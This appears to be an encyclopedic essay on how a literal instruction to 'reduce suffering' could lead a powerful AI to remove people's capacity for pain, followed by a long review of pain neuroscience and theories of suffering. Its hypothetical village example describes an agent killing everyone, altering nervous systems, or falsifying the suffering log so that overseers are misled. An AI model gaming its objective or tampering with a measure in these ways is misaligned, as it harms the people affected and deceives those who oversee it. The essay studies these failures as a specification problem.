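# Removing the capacity for pain as a literal way to "reduce suffering"

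## The instruction to reduce suffering and five ways to carry it out

Removing the capacity for pain is one way to carry out an instruction to reduce suffering. Suppose someone builds a very powerful machine and gives it that instruction. The machine identifies the brain structures that allow people to feel pain and removes them from everybody. Diseases, accidents and cruelty continue, but nobody feels pain from them any more. This reduces suffering, so the machine has literally carried out the instruction. The person who gave it presumably meant for the machine to cure the diseases, prevent the accidents and stop the cruelty.

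Philosophers and AI researchers use cases like this one to test definitions of welfare. A definition can sound like a good summary of what people care about and still have terrible results when an agent pursues it without limit and with no other concern. The closest published example is in the *Intelligence Explosion FAQ* from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the risks of advanced AI. According to the FAQ, if programmers define harm as human pain, a superintelligence (a machine much smarter than the best human minds) "could rewire humans so that they don't feel pain". The FAQ covers the idea in one sentence, and most writers have instead discussed a grimmer outcome, in which the machine kills everyone.

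### Pain, nociception and suffering

Everyday speech does not distinguish between several things that an agent could act on separately. One is nociception, the nervous system's detection and signalling of damaging or potentially damaging stimuli, such as heat that could burn the skin. Nociception can raise a person's blood pressure or make a hand jerk away from a hot pan, but it need not cause any felt pain, as the University of California, San Francisco's page *Nociception versus Pain* points out.

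The International Association for the Study of Pain (IASP) defines pain as "an unpleasant sensory and emotional experience" that accompanies actual or potential tissue damage, or resembles one that does. In a note to the definition, it adds that pain cannot be inferred solely from activity in sensory neurons. The machine in the example could therefore block the signals from these neurons, or leave the signals running and abolish only the experience they usually lead to.

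IASP adopted this wording in 2020. Its older definition, from 1979, also covered experiences "described in terms of such damage". *The Revised IASP definition of pain* (Raja, Carr and colleagues, 2020) explains that the task force revising the definition wanted to remove that phrase because it implied that a creature must be able to talk to be in pain. Peter Singer and two other philosophers who advised the task force objected that the old definition confused what it is to be in pain with how an observer can tell. An agent that has to detect suffering through instruments or reports can make the same mistake, with worse results.

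Suffering here means unpleasant experience in general, including grief, fear and despair as well as bodily pain, though other definitions exist. A being's capacity for suffering is whatever in it makes it able to suffer, so even a contented person has this capacity.

The remaining terms come from the study of agents and their goals. An objective function assigns each outcome a number, which an agent tries to maximize or minimize. Since no agent can observe other people's suffering directly, it will usually work with a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what its designers care about, such as answers to a questionnaire or the level of a stress hormone in the blood. A literal solution is an outcome that satisfies the words of an objective but defeats its purpose.

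The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), calls such an outcome a perverse instantiation. John Danaher, in a commentary for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, describes one of Bostrom's examples. Programmers give an AI the goal of making people smile and expect it to tell jokes. Instead, it paralyses everyone's facial muscles into a permanent grin. When the programmers rule out direct interference with those muscles, the AI stimulates the part of the brain that controls them. Bostrom writes that a machine with the similar goal of making people happy "may indeed understand that this is not what we meant". But its goal doesn't refer to what the programmers meant, so understanding this wouldn't change what it pursues, though it might help it hide its plans.

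### The example in philosophy and AI writing

Stories about wishes are much older than computers. In *Superintelligence 12*, a 2014 post for a reading group on Bostrom's book, Katja Grace mentions genies and King Midas, and says the idea had been applied to AI by 1947 at the latest, when Jack Williamson published "With Folded Hands". Williamson's robots are directed to serve people and guard them from harm. They forbid anything that might be dangerous and lobotomise people who resist, who then live happily under the robots' care. The story is closer to the opening example than most of the later philosophy is, because the robots change the unhappy person and leave the cause of the unhappiness in place.

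Philosophical discussion usually starts with a two-page note that R. N. Smart published in the journal *Mind* in 1958. Smart was attacking negative utilitarianism, the family of views on which reducing suffering is the only moral aim or takes priority over increasing happiness. He objected that it would favour the painless destruction of humanity.

In *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, the field's dominant textbook, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig describe a designer who wants to minimise human suffering and writes this aim as an additive reward function over time. The machine therefore tries to minimise the total suffering across all periods. But humans, they write, will always find a way to suffer, even in paradise, so the machine's best decision is to "terminate the human race as soon as possible – no humans, no suffering". MIRI's *Russell and Norvig on Friendly AI* reproduces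 the passage. Russell and Norvig use the case, in which the machine has no ill will, to show how hard it is to specify the right objective. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) also makes the point that poorly specified objectives can produce dangerous behaviour without malevolence in the machine.

Muehlhauser and Helm (2012), in *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, cite both Smart and the textbook, and they build a general test out of the idea. An unstoppable genie appears and announces that it will return in fifty years. On its return somebody must hand it a consistent set of moral principles, which it will then enforce throughout the universe, with no exceptions and no second thoughts. They call it a Golem Genie, after the creature of Jewish folklore that in some stories does exactly as its master says, for example polishing a dish until it is as thin as paper. Muehlhauser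 and Helm trace the danger to a pair of properties:

- **Superpower:** the genie can reshape reality to an unprecedented degree, so it reaches its goals by efficient methods that people do not expect.
- **Literalness:** the genie recognises only precise specifications of rules and values, and it will act in ways that violate what humans call common sense.

People can notice and stop the damage done by a literal-minded servant with ordinary powers. Superpower removes that chance, which is why a small gap in the wording of the principles matters so much in their scenario.

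Muehlhauser and Helm then consider what a real-world machine with the genie's two properties would do under different moral theories. If its goal is to minimise human suffering, they write, "it seems" that it would find a way to kill everyone painlessly. If its goal is to satisfy human desires, it might rewire people so that they desire nothing except to lie on the ground. It is a little odd that they raise rewiring for desire but not for suffering, where it would work just as well, since a machine that can remove desires from a brain can presumably remove pain too.

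Later papers mostly kept the version in which the machine kills people. *Good Machine, Nice Machine, Superintelligent* (Connolly, Althaus and Skipper, 2015), a case for a student ethics competition, retells Muehlhauser and Helm's argument with a machine that euthanises all humans. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025) still cites the textbook's pages on the dangers of AI when it argues that international law obliges states to regulate AI, and it also focuses on human extinction. Removing the capacity for pain is less drastic than killing but harder to argue against, because the objection that killing people is wrong does not apply to a machine that leaves everyone alive and out of pain.

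Some doubt that any real system would behave like the genie. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that a single-minded maximiser would have to list every possible obstacle to its goal and every strategy for removing each one, which no computer could ever finish, and concludes that such a machine is extremely unlikely to exterminate humanity. Muehlhauser and Helm limit their claims to a future machine whose goal system assigns value to states of the world, and set aside the learning systems of their day. These reservations about what people will build and what it could do leave open whether a given definition of welfare ranks outcomes correctly. A very short list of outcomes is enough to examine that question.

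### The village

A hypothetical village has 100 people over 40 years, or 4,000 person-years. Each villager has 10 units of suffering a year (6 of bodily pain and 4 of other distress) and 30 units of happiness. Over the 40 years, the village therefore has 40,000 units of suffering (24,000 of bodily pain and 16,000 of other distress) and 120,000 units of happiness. The villagers record their suffering in a log, which is accurate unless someone tampers with it.

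An agent has five routes open to it, each of which takes effect at once:

- **Curing the causes:** it treats the illnesses, makes the work safer, settles the feuds, and so on.
- **Removing pain:** it alters the villagers' nervous systems so that they can no longer feel bodily pain.
- **Removing all unpleasant feeling:** it does the same for grief, fear and every other form of distress.
- **Ending the subjects:** it kills everyone painlessly.
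- **Silencing the measure:** it fixes every entry in the log at zero and leaves the villagers as they are.

| Route | Suffering | Recorded suffering | Happiness | Cost |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| No action | 40,000 | 40,000 | 120,000 | 0 |
| Curing the causes | 2,000 | 2,000 | 120,000 | 1,000 |
| Removing pain | 16,000 | 16,000 | 100,000 | 80 |
| Removing all unpleasant feeling | 0 | 0 | 80,000 | 100 |
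| Ending the subjects | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Silencing the measure | 40,000 | 0 | 120,000 | 5 |

These numbers are invented to keep the arithmetic easy and are not estimates about real people. Effort is in arbitrary units. Happiness falls from 30 units per person a year to 25 when the agent removes pain, and to 20 when it removes all unpleasant feeling. These drops represent whatever else people would lose along with the capacity. A reader who thinks people would lose nothing else can put 120,000 in both cells without changing any of the choices below.

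Taken literally, the instruction to reduce suffering does not determine which of the five ways the agent should choose. Four of them lower the total from 40,000, so the agent would obey by taking any of those four. To get a decision, the designer has to replace the instruction with an objective function, and the obvious candidate is to minimise total suffering. Under that objective, removing all unpleasant feeling and ending the subjects tie at zero, followed by curing the causes at 2,000 and removing pain at 16,000.

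The designer must also say how the agent should break ties. A natural rule is to choose the tied route that takes the least effort. Killing the villagers takes 10 units of effort and removing all their unpleasant feelings takes 100, so the agent kills them.

Cost matters only when totals are equal, so even a free cure would lose if it left 2,000 units of suffering. To win, a cure would have to leave no suffering and cost less than 10. In their remark about paradise, Russell and Norvig in effect deny that any cure could leave no suffering. The village example also helps explain their phrase "as soon as possible". With an additive total, each year of delay adds another 1,000 units (100 people with 10 units each), so an agent that intends to kill has a reason to hurry.

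Their conclusion goes further than their premises support, though. If people will always find a way to suffer "given the way humans are", improving the world around them cannot end suffering, but changing the way humans are still could. In the village, that brings the total to zero, just as killing does, and the agent chooses killing only because of the rule about cost. If the designer had told it to settle ties by happiness instead, it would have removed all unpleasant feeling, which leaves 80,000 units of happiness, while killing leaves none. The tie also depends on the operation working on everyone. If it failed on a single villager, that person would have 400 units of suffering over the 40 years, and the agent would choose killing (supposing that it never fails) whatever the rule for ties.

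So far the agent has had direct access to the suffering. Suppose instead that the designer needs a target the agent can observe, and tells it to minimise the total in the log. Three options now bring that total to zero: removing all unpleasant feeling at a cost of 100, ending the subjects at 10, and silencing the measure at 5. Under the same rule for ties, the agent falsifies the log. The villagers suffer as much as if it had done nothing, and anyone who reads the log will believe that the problem is over. Muehlhauser and Helm mention a similar failure in reinforcement learners, agents whose only goal is to maximise a reward signal. Such an agent may take control of the signal and stop doing what the signal was meant to encourage.

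Neither objective has yet produced the case at the start of this section, in which people survive and lose only their pain, but two changes together will. First, the agent acts on real suffering again but has no means of killing anyone. It then removes all unpleasant feeling, because that is the only remaining way to reach zero. Second, the designer replaces "suffering" in the objective with "pain", as in MIRI's definition of harm. Removing pain and removing all unpleasant feeling both bring bodily pain to zero, but removing only pain costs 20 less, so the agent chooses it. The villagers keep their 16,000 units of grief, fear and other distress. Whether they also keep the reflexes that pull a hand out of the fire depends on where in the nervous system the agent makes its cut.

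## Where pain can be switched off in the nervous system, and what people without it lose

The withdrawal reflex runs through the spinal cord and does not need the brain, so it can survive the loss of pain. Mutations, strokes and surgery have interrupted the pain signal at several points, and the people affected have lost different things.

### Is there a pain centre?

Pain signals start in nociceptors, nerve cells with endings in the skin, joints and organs that respond to harmful heat, pressure or chemicals. A nociceptor produces electrical pulses by letting charged sodium atoms in through channels in its membrane. One of these channels, Nav1.7, is especially important for human pain. The pulses travel to the dorsal horn, at the back of the spinal cord, where the nociceptor passes the signal to other neurons. Some lead to the muscles and produce the withdrawal reflex, while others lead to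 the brain.

Pain signals travel from the spinal cord to the brain mainly through the anterolateral tract. In *Differential modification of ascending spinal outputs in acute and chronic pain states*, Yarmolinsky, Zeng and MacKinnon-Booth (2025) recorded from the mouse spinal neurons that feed this tract. In healthy mice, some of these neurons responded only to cooling or only to warming, while another group responded to both harmful heat and harmful pressure.

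In the brain, the pain signal takes several paths. Viellard, Bouali-Benazzouz and colleagues (2024), in *Modulating Neural Circuits of Pain in Preclinical Models*, describe a path through the outer part of the thalamus, the brain's main relay station, to the somatosensory cortex, which registers where a pain is and how strong it is. A path through the inner part of the thalamus leads to regions involved in emotion: the anterior cingulate cortex, on the inner surface of each hemisphere, and the insula, a fold of cortex hidden behind the temples. A third path goes through the brainstem to the amygdala, another region involved in emotion. The Salk Institute (2025) has reported that, in mice, a path for pain's unpleasantness also runs through the thalamus. Researchers previously thought that the thalamus handled the sensory side of pain and the brainstem path handled its unpleasantness. Cutting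 only the brainstem path might therefore leave much of the unpleasantness in place.

Neurons in the midbrain and brainstem also send signals down to the spinal cord that can strengthen or weaken pain signals there before they reach the brain. Researchers have known since the early 1970s that electrically stimulating one midbrain region, the periaqueductal grey, relieves pain.

Brain scans of people in pain show activity in many of these regions, which researchers together named the "pain matrix". Most researchers now think that pain arises from interactions across a distributed network whose parts all have other jobs too, not from a dedicated system that a surgeon or a machine could remove, as the name suggests. Cascella, Siano and colleagues (2026), in *From the Pain Matrix to Functional Networks*, explain why many researchers have moved away from the idea of a dedicated system. The same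 regions respond to striking but painless things, the size of their response does not reliably match how much pain the person feels, and they respond about as strongly in people who have never felt pain.

Some researchers still argue that one region has a special role in pain, usually the posterior insula. In 2012 Laure Mazzola and colleagues reviewed more than 4,000 electrical stimulations of the cortex in people with epilepsy. Only about 1.4 per cent caused pain, and those were concentrated in the posterior insula and the cortex next to it. In 2015 Andrew Segerdahl and colleagues found that blood flow in the same area rose and fell with a slow burning pain. Karen Davis and colleagues replied that this did not show that the area was specific to pain.

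In 2016, Justin Feinstein and colleagues described a patient who felt pain and found it unpleasant, even though a brain infection had badly damaged his insula, anterior cingulate cortex and amygdala on both sides. His case is hard to reconcile with a simple account in which one brain centre produces pain, though he is only one patient and his brain had had many years to adapt. The stimulation results also fit the network view, because stimulating one spot could cause pain by activating the network, even if pain doesn't arise at that spot. If the network view is right, an agent that wanted to remove pain couldn't do so by taking out a single part of the brain. It would have to stop the signal before it spread or change how the network processes it.

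### Blocking the incoming signal

Mail & Guardian's *The boy who could walk on hot coals* (2006) describes a boy in northern Pakistan who earned money by walking on burning coals and putting knives through his arms, neither of which hurt him. He died shortly before his fourteenth birthday after jumping off a roof while playing with friends. Geneticists at Cambridge who had taken an interest in him went on to study six people from three related families who had also never felt pain. All six had cuts and bruises, and most had broken bones.

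*An SCN9A channelopathy causes congenital inability to experience pain* (2006) traces the condition in three families to SCN9A, the gene for part of the Nav1.7 channel. Each family had a different mutation, and every affected person had inherited two faulty copies of the gene. The mutations cut the protein short, so these people had no working Nav1.7. They were otherwise healthy.

Cox, Sheynin and colleagues (2010), in *Congenital Insensitivity to Pain*, examined three sisters from a Bedouin family in Israel, aged 15, 5 and 3, who could not feel pain. The girls had burns, broken bones and bone infections, and had lost toes. They had bitten off the tips of their tongues and pulled out their own teeth. One had a broken shin that her family noticed only because she limped. They could still feel a light touch, and their intelligence was normal.

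The same paper describes a British girl who broke a bone in her foot when she was four. Because she showed no pain, her doctors mistook the redness for a skin infection, and nobody X-rayed the foot for weeks. By the age of five she had learned, through teaching and reasoning, not to bite her fingers. She still got upset at the sight of blood, which shows that a child who feels no pain from an injury can still feel some distress about it.

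Damage can also build up slowly. Most people shift their weight off a sore knee or rest a sprained ankle, usually without thinking about it. *Mutant SCN9A Susceptible to Charcot Neuroarthropathy* (Xie, Tang and colleagues, 2021) describes a 42-year-old Chinese man who did not feel the pain that prompts this. He had bitten his fingers as a baby, suffered painless fractures from the age of ten, and burned his fingers on cigarettes once he started smoking. In his thirties his joints became swollen, unstable and deformed, a condition called Charcot neuroarthropathy. Doctors usually attribute it to many small, unnoticed injuries. It is much more common in people with diabetes, and Xie and colleagues say it is not typical of Nav1.7 loss, so his case is probably worse than average.

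A girl described by Marchi, Provitera and colleagues (2018), in *A novel SCN9A splicing mutation in a compound heterozygous girl*, did much better. One of her two faulty copies of the gene had the same mutation as the Bedouin sisters' copies. She excelled at school and learned to avoid accidents with her family's support, but she still broke her elbow without feeling it and had several ear infections that perforated her eardrum. There are too few cases to tell how much of the difference was due to upbringing. Her case suggests that rules and supervision can partly replace the protection that pain provides, though they helped her least with problems no one could see, such as infections inside the ear.

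Some of these people die young, though not always because they cannot feel pain. People with a related condition, congenital insensitivity to pain with anhidrosis (CIPA), feel no pain and also cannot sweat. CIPA results from mutations in a different gene, NTRK1, which carries the instructions for a receptor for nerve growth factor. The main cause of death in children with CIPA is overheating, according to *From the Destruction of Two Lumbar Segments to Thoracic‐Lumbar‐Pelvic Fusion* (Jiao, Tian and Cai, 2023). These children overheat because they cannot sweat, so their death rate is a poor guide to what would happen to people who lost only pain.

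People without Nav1.7 sweat normally. The deaths that seem to result from missing pain are those of people like the boy in Pakistan, who had never learned from a painful fall to fear roofs. The older brother of Xie and colleagues' patient had similar symptoms and also died in an accident. These individual cases don't give a death rate, and a reliable one would be hard to get because the condition is so rare. According to *Post-operative analgesic regime in a patient with congenital indifference to pain*, even the broader group of disorders it belongs to has only a few hundred known patients worldwide.

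Damage to bones and joints, by contrast, occurs in both conditions. Jiao and colleagues describe a woman with CIPA who broke bones in her legs seven times between the ages of two and five. Vertebrae in her lower back later collapsed, and she needed five spinal operations between 2010 and 2016. Jiao and colleagues attribute much of this to her inability to feel pain, though they say that some features of the disease, such as weak bones, remain unexplained.

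The evidence suggests that people without Nav1.7 lack one step in the transmission of pain signals rather than the whole capacity for pain. *SCN9A variant in a family of mixed breed dogs*, which describes two dogs with fractures and burns like those of the human patients, cites research suggesting that nociceptors without the channel remain largely active. On that account, the nociceptors still detect harm but fail to pass the signal to the spinal cord, and the brain could presumably respond if the signal reached it.

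*Neuropathic pain in a patient with congenital insensitivity to pain* describes a 37-year-old woman with no working Nav1.7 who had never felt ordinary pain. After giving birth, she developed symptoms that she readily called pain and that looked like neuropathic pain, the kind that comes from the nervous system itself. GeneReviews' *Congenital Insensitivity to Pain Overview* mentions that a few other people with congenital insensitivity have had it too. So blocking the signal removes the usual cause of pain but, at least in some people, leaves the brain capable of it. An agent whose objective was to eliminate all pain would have to do more than block the signal.

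### Removing the unpleasantness

In 1928 the Viennese psychiatrists Paul Schilder and Erwin Stengel described a brain-damaged woman who hardly reacted when they pricked, pinched or struck her, although she could feel what they were doing. They called her condition pain asymbolia. Sixty years later Marcelo Berthier and two colleagues reported on six more patients. All six could tell sharp from dull and recognised painful stimuli, but they did not pull away or show the normal emotions, and some smiled or laughed during the tests. All of them had damage to the insula. (Feinstein's patient, who had even more damage there and still minded pain, shows that this cannot be the whole explanation.)

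The philosopher Nikola Grahek made these patients famous in *Feeling Pain and Being in Pain*. He argues that pain has parts that normally occur together but can be separated. On his account, the patients still feel the sensation, with its location and intensity, but it isn't painful, doesn't matter to them, and no longer moves them to do anything. If Grahek is right, it is possible in principle to remove what is bad about pain and keep the information.

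Colin Klein, another philosopher, disagrees. He thinks a pain is like an order to protect part of the body, such as "keep your weight off that ankle". An order only motivates people who accept its authority, and Klein thinks people normally accept pain's authority because they care about their bodies. In his view, patients with asymbolia still receive the order but have stopped caring about the body it is meant to protect.

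The patients' indifference extends well beyond pain, which favours Klein. Berthier and his colleagues found that the patients also failed to react to threatening gestures, and that most failed to react to spoken threats. Nobody feels pain when an examiner pretends to hit them, so losing only the unpleasantness of pain would not explain why the patients don't flinch. Grahek's defenders can answer that a stroke can damage several functions at once, and that damage to the insula might separately remove the unpleasantness of pain and the response to threats. Six patients are too few to decide between these accounts. But if Klein is right, an agent that gave everyone asymbolia would be removing people's concern for their own safety, and the relief from pain would be a by-product.

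Surgeons have produced a similar condition on purpose. Lobotomy, which cuts connections between the frontal lobes and the rest of the brain, was mainly a treatment for mental illness, but in the 1940s the American lobotomists Walter Freeman and James Watts also performed it on people with severe pain from physical disease. Patients typically said afterwards that the pain was still there but no longer bothered them. They stopped asking for drugs, though many still winced at a pinprick. They also tended to become passive and emotionally flat and to lose the ability to plan, so it is hard to say how much of their relief was specific to pain and how much came from a general indifference.

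Cingulotomy is a smaller operation that destroys a little tissue in the anterior cingulate cortex on both sides. In 2016 Justin Sharim and Nader Pouratian reviewed eleven studies of it, with 224 patients, and found that more than 60 per cent of the patients had significant relief. In one of the better-documented series, from 1999, Harold Wilkinson and colleagues operated on 23 people with chronic pain that was not due to cancer. Of the 18 they were able to follow up over the long term, 13 (72 per cent) said their pain had improved. If the other five got no benefit, the success rate falls to 57 per cent. The study also had no comparison group, and people who have agreed to brain surgery after everything else has failed may be inclined to report that it helped.

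Cingulotomy is much gentler than lobotomy, but it still impairs some abilities. Ronald Cohen and colleagues tested patients before and after the operation and found that afterward the patients started fewer actions on their own and did worse on tasks that required focused and sustained attention, though most of their other mental abilities were intact. The losses make sense because the brain region the operation damages helps people notice that something, such as pain, needs attention and begin to act on it.

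In newer animal experiments, researchers have tried to separate the unpleasantness of pain from the sensation more precisely. The anterior cingulate cortex contains neurons with mu-opioid receptors, the molecules on which morphine acts. *Mu-opioid and nociceptin receptors show divergent, cell-type-specific actions* reviews experiments in which researchers activated these receptors in rats. Rats with and without nerve injuries responded to touch and heat as before, but the injured rats came to prefer the place where they had received the treatment, which suggests that the treatment relieved something unpleasant.

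*Mimicking opioid analgesia in cortical pain circuits* (2024), a preprint whose final version *Nature* published in January 2026, turns the idea into a gene therapy. The researchers first used machine learning to track the behaviour of mice and made long-term recordings from cingulate neurons. After a nerve injury, the mice behaved as if they were in an unpleasant state, and the activity of these neurons showed a lasting change. Morphine reversed this change and reduced the behaviour that reflects how much an animal minds pain, but it did not alter the animals' reflexes or their ability to detect a stimulus.

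The researchers then tried to reproduce this without morphine. They built a stretch of DNA that switches on an attached gene in neurons that make the mu-opioid receptor. This gene produces an artificial receptor that does nothing until the animal receives a matching drug, which then quiets those neurons. The experimenter controls when the effect starts, and Viellard and colleagues explain that it is temporary because drugs of this kind work for a few hours. In mice with long-lasting nerve pain, the therapy had the same pain-relieving effects as morphine.

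Penn Medicine's *Gene therapy ‘switch’ may offer non-addictive pain relief* (2026) adds that the treatment did not affect normal sensation or trigger the reward pathways that can lead to addiction, and compares it to a volume knob that turns down only the pain station. That comparison may be too simple, because Viellard and colleagues describe mouse experiments in which stimulating the anterior cingulate cortex made neurons in the spinal cord more excitable and the animals more sensitive to pain, so the region can also affect the sensory side of pain. Nobody has tried the therapy in people, who could report whether pain still bothered them and whether other things had stopped bothering them too.

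### Turning down pain and distress together

Jo Cameron, a retired teacher from Scotland, was in her mid-sixties before she learned that she was unusual. A doctor found that her hip had badly degenerated, although it had not hurt. A year later she had a hand operation that most people find very painful, and she needed almost no painkillers. Her anaesthetist referred her to pain geneticists in London. Abdella Habib and colleagues published her case in 2019.

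She told them that she often noticed burns only when she smelled her own flesh. She had felt no pain from cuts or broken bones, and her wounds tended to heal quickly. Her mood distinguishes her from people without Nav1.7. She scored zero on standard questionnaires for anxiety and depression and said that she never panicked, even in a recent car accident. She was also forgetful, and would lose her keys or forget a word mid-sentence.

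Habib and colleagues found two variations in her DNA that affect an enzyme called FAAH. This enzyme breaks down anandamide, a substance the body makes that acts on some of the same receptors as cannabis. One was a fairly common variant that makes the enzyme less active. The other was a small deletion next to the FAAH gene, in a stretch of DNA the researchers named FAAH-OUT. Her blood contained unusually high levels of anandamide, which might explain her good mood and forgetfulness as well as her lack of pain.

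In 2023 Hajar Mikaeili and colleagues found that FAAH-OUT normally helps keep the FAAH gene active in human cells, and that the part Cameron lacks is needed for this. But they also found that more than a thousand genes differed in activity between her skin cells and other people's, including genes involved in bone repair, mood and the body's own opioids. Some of these differences may contribute to her condition, and others may be unrelated.

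A trial reported in 2012 gives reason to doubt that less FAAH simply means less pain. Kimberly Huggins and colleagues tested a drug that blocks FAAH in 74 people with painful arthritis of the knee. The drug shut down more than 96 per cent of the enzyme's activity and raised anandamide levels, but it relieved pain no better than a placebo. Perhaps the enzyme has to be low from birth, or in the right tissues, or perhaps Cameron's painlessness comes from another effect of the deletion. Her case alone isn't enough to tell which explanation is right, and some of what is unusual about her may simply be her temperament.

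It is also unclear how much distress she really lacks. The anxiety and depression questionnaires ask about the previous two weeks, so a score of zero shows that a person is calm and content at the time, but not that she is unable to grieve. Her long and apparently happy life also doesn't establish that others would do as well. She came to doctors' attention because she had reached her sixties in good spirits, and anyone with the same mutation who died in childhood would be missing from the record. Writers who want traits like hers to spread need to account for this.

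### What the changes would do in the village

Of these conditions, loss of Nav1.7 is the best model for removing pain, since it leaves people able to grieve and worry. Asymbolia comes close to the same result, because on IASP's definition a sensation that isn't unpleasant is not pain, even if the person feeling it calls it pain. An agent minimising bodily suffering could therefore be indifferent between the two, but the difference should matter to the villagers. Without Nav1.7 they would not feel that something is wrong, but they would usually act if they found out some other way, for example by seeing blood. With asymbolia they would know about the injury but lack the motive to act.

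Cameron comes closest to having no unpleasant feelings, though she still has some, and she loses more than people who lack only pain. Anxiety warns people about injuries that haven't happened yet, so someone who feels neither pain nor anxiety lacks a warning that might have prevented an accident as well as the one that pain gives during it.

The village table assumes that removing pain leaves 16,000 units of other distress and that everyone still lives the full 40 years. The medical cases make both assumptions doubtful. Suppose that accidents and hidden infections shorten the villagers' lives to an average of 30 years. The village then has 3,000 person-years instead of 4,000, and at 4 units of other distress per person-year, the total falls to 12,000. The villagers have lost a quarter of their lives, but an agent that minimises total suffering counts this as an improvement. Because longer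 lives would add to the total, the agent would have no reason to teach the villagers the rules that helped Marchi and colleagues' patient, and some reason to withhold them.

The agent would protect the villagers from injury only if injuries caused enough distress. If disability and bereavement raised other distress from 4 units a year to 6, for example, the total over those 30 years would be 18,000, which is worse than the 16,000 in the table. An agent that could also remove this distress would not have to protect the villagers at all.

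### Removing chronic pain and keeping the warning

Pain varies in how useful it is as a warning. Sharp pain from a hot pan prompts a person to move their hand, but pain that lasts for years after an injury has healed is often not a sign of anything they can act on. If the two depend on different circuits, a treatment could remove the lasting pain and keep the sharp pain that warns of injury.

Experiments on mice published in 2026 suggest that chronic pain and the pain that warns of injury use at least partly separate circuits. In *Newly identified chronic pain circuit offers pathways to new treatments*, Chrobak describes how Xiaoke Chen's team at Stanford started from brainstem neurons known to make animals more sensitive to pain and traced their connections backwards. They found a loop that runs from the spinal cord through the thalamus, cortex and brainstem and back to the spinal cord.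 Mice with nerve damage or inflammation shrink away from even a gentle touch. When the researchers silenced the loop, the mice tolerated gentle touches again and still pulled away from harsh ones.

In healthy mice, silencing any one station of the loop hardly changed how the animals responded to harmful stimuli, according to *Deconstruction of a spino-brain-spinal cord circuit drives chronic mechanical pain*. Repeatedly activating a station made them oversensitive to touch, and Chrobak reports that the oversensitivity lasted for weeks. The loop therefore seems to be both necessary and sufficient for this kind of oversensitivity.

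Other chronic pain may have other causes. WashU's *Scientists identify brain’s brake that shuts off chronic pain* (2026) concerns the locus coeruleus, a small group of cells in the brainstem. Long-lasting nerve pain seems to weaken the opioid receptors that normally calm these cells. The researchers hope to develop treatments that act on those receptors without affecting the rest of the nervous system.

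These results are encouraging but a long way from a safe cure. Chen's team still has to find out whether similar changes occur in people. Their main test was how readily a mouse pulls its paw away, which measures oversensitivity well but doesn't reveal much about how bad the animal feels. Oversensitivity can also be useful, because tenderness makes people keep weight off an injured ankle while it heals. Chen says it is "still a mystery" why a special circuit for chronic pain exists, and suggests that it may be involved in detecting damage inside the body. It is hard to know what people would lose without the circuit until someone knows what it is for.

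But if it works in the village, and two-thirds of the villagers' bodily pain is chronic and serves no purpose, removing that portion would cut bodily pain from 24,000 units to 8,000 and total suffering from 40,000 to 24,000. The villagers would keep the pain that protects them. An agent choosing between this and removing all bodily pain would still remove all of it, because that would leave only 16,000 units of suffering, unless it expected the resulting injuries to add more than 8,000 units of distress.

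## Defining suffering in terms that can be observed

The village table counts suffering in units, although no one has settled what to count. A designer writing the agent's objective function would have to settle this, and would probably want an objective definition. "Objective" has several meanings, and a definition that is objective in one sense may not be in another.

### What "objective" can mean

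Sometimes people call a fact objective because an outsider can measure it. Anyone with a thermometer can check whether a child has a temperature of 39 degrees. Sometimes they call a definition objective because it contains no value words, such as "bad" or "harm", so people who disagree about values would still apply it in the same way. And sometimes they call a statement objective because it is true whatever anyone thinks, as it was true that the Earth went round the Sun even when nearly everyone believed the opposite.

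Suppose a villager counts as suffering whenever the village council has put her name on a list. Anyone can read the list, and the definition contains no value words, but the council could end all the suffering in the village by voting to tear up the list. Suppose instead that she counts as suffering whenever she has an experience she wants to stop. This definition also contains no value words, and no vote can change whether it applies to her. But nobody else can observe her experience directly, so an outsider has to infer it from her words, behaviour or brain. Value words can cause trouble even when they describe something observable that doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. Doctors can measure a broken finger, for example, but calling it an injury implies that the finger has changed for the worse.

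The philosopher John Searle drew a related distinction in *The Construction of Social Reality* (1995). A pain is subjective in the sense that it exists only while someone feels it, but the statement that a certain person is in pain can still be objectively true. Because suffering is private, however, it is hard to measure, which is a serious problem for a designer whose agent relies on measurements.

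### Four accounts of suffering

For example, a potter in the village whose pain signals the agent has blocked might lean on a hot kiln without noticing and burn her hands too badly to work. Whether she is suffering depends on how suffering is defined.

The simplest account is that suffering is a felt quality, so an experience is suffering just because it feels bad. On this account, the potter's burns cause her no suffering because she doesn't feel them, but her despair about losing her work is suffering. The usual objection is that a burn, nausea and grief feel very different, and people who attend closely to them can't find an ingredient they all share. Shelly Kagan suggested an answer in *The Limits of Well-Being* (1992), where he compared pleasantness to the volume of a sound. A trumpet and a voice may have no note in common, but each can be louder or softer. If unpleasantness works like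 that, there is a single thing to measure, although nobody has an instrument for it.

Derek Parfit, in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), thought that pains are alike in that the people who have them want them to stop, not in sharing a distinctive quality. In his view, a pain is worse the more the person wants it to stop. Chris Heathwood's more detailed version holds, roughly, that an experience is unpleasant when the person having it wants, at that moment and for its own sake, not to be having it. These qualifications keep the definition from counting as unpleasant a driver's pleasant drowsiness, which he wants to stop only because it might make him crash, or an evening that someone enjoyed but regrets the next day.

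Parfit's and Heathwood's accounts give the same result for the potter as the felt-quality account. She suffers from her despair because she wants it to stop. Her wish for her hands to heal does not count because it is about her hands, not an experience. But if suffering is an experience its subject wants to stop, an agent can end it by removing the wish and leaving the feeling unchanged, which would not work on the felt-quality account.

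Critics of this account say that people want a pain to stop because it is unpleasant, not the other way around. If they are right, an agent that removed only the wish would leave the potter in a terrible state that she no longer objected to, which is impossible on Heathwood's account. Both sides can explain the lobotomy patients who said their pain was still there but no longer bothered them. Heathwood's defenders can hold that the operation removed the wish and therefore the suffering, while the critics can hold that it removed the unpleasantness and the wish disappeared as a result.

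Klein's theory that a pain is a bodily command gives another answer. The potter receives no command to protect her hands, so she is not in pain. She still feels hunger, thirst and itching, which Klein also treats as commands. If the agent instead gave a villager asymbolia, she would still receive the commands and so, on Klein's view, still be in pain. But she wouldn't want the pain to stop, so for Parfit and Heathwood she would not be suffering from it. An agent that minimised commands would register no improvement in her. Commands may explain what pain does for the body, but they don't explain what is awful about it. Klein himself distinguishes pain from suffering, which seems wise, since a soldier can take orders without suffering.

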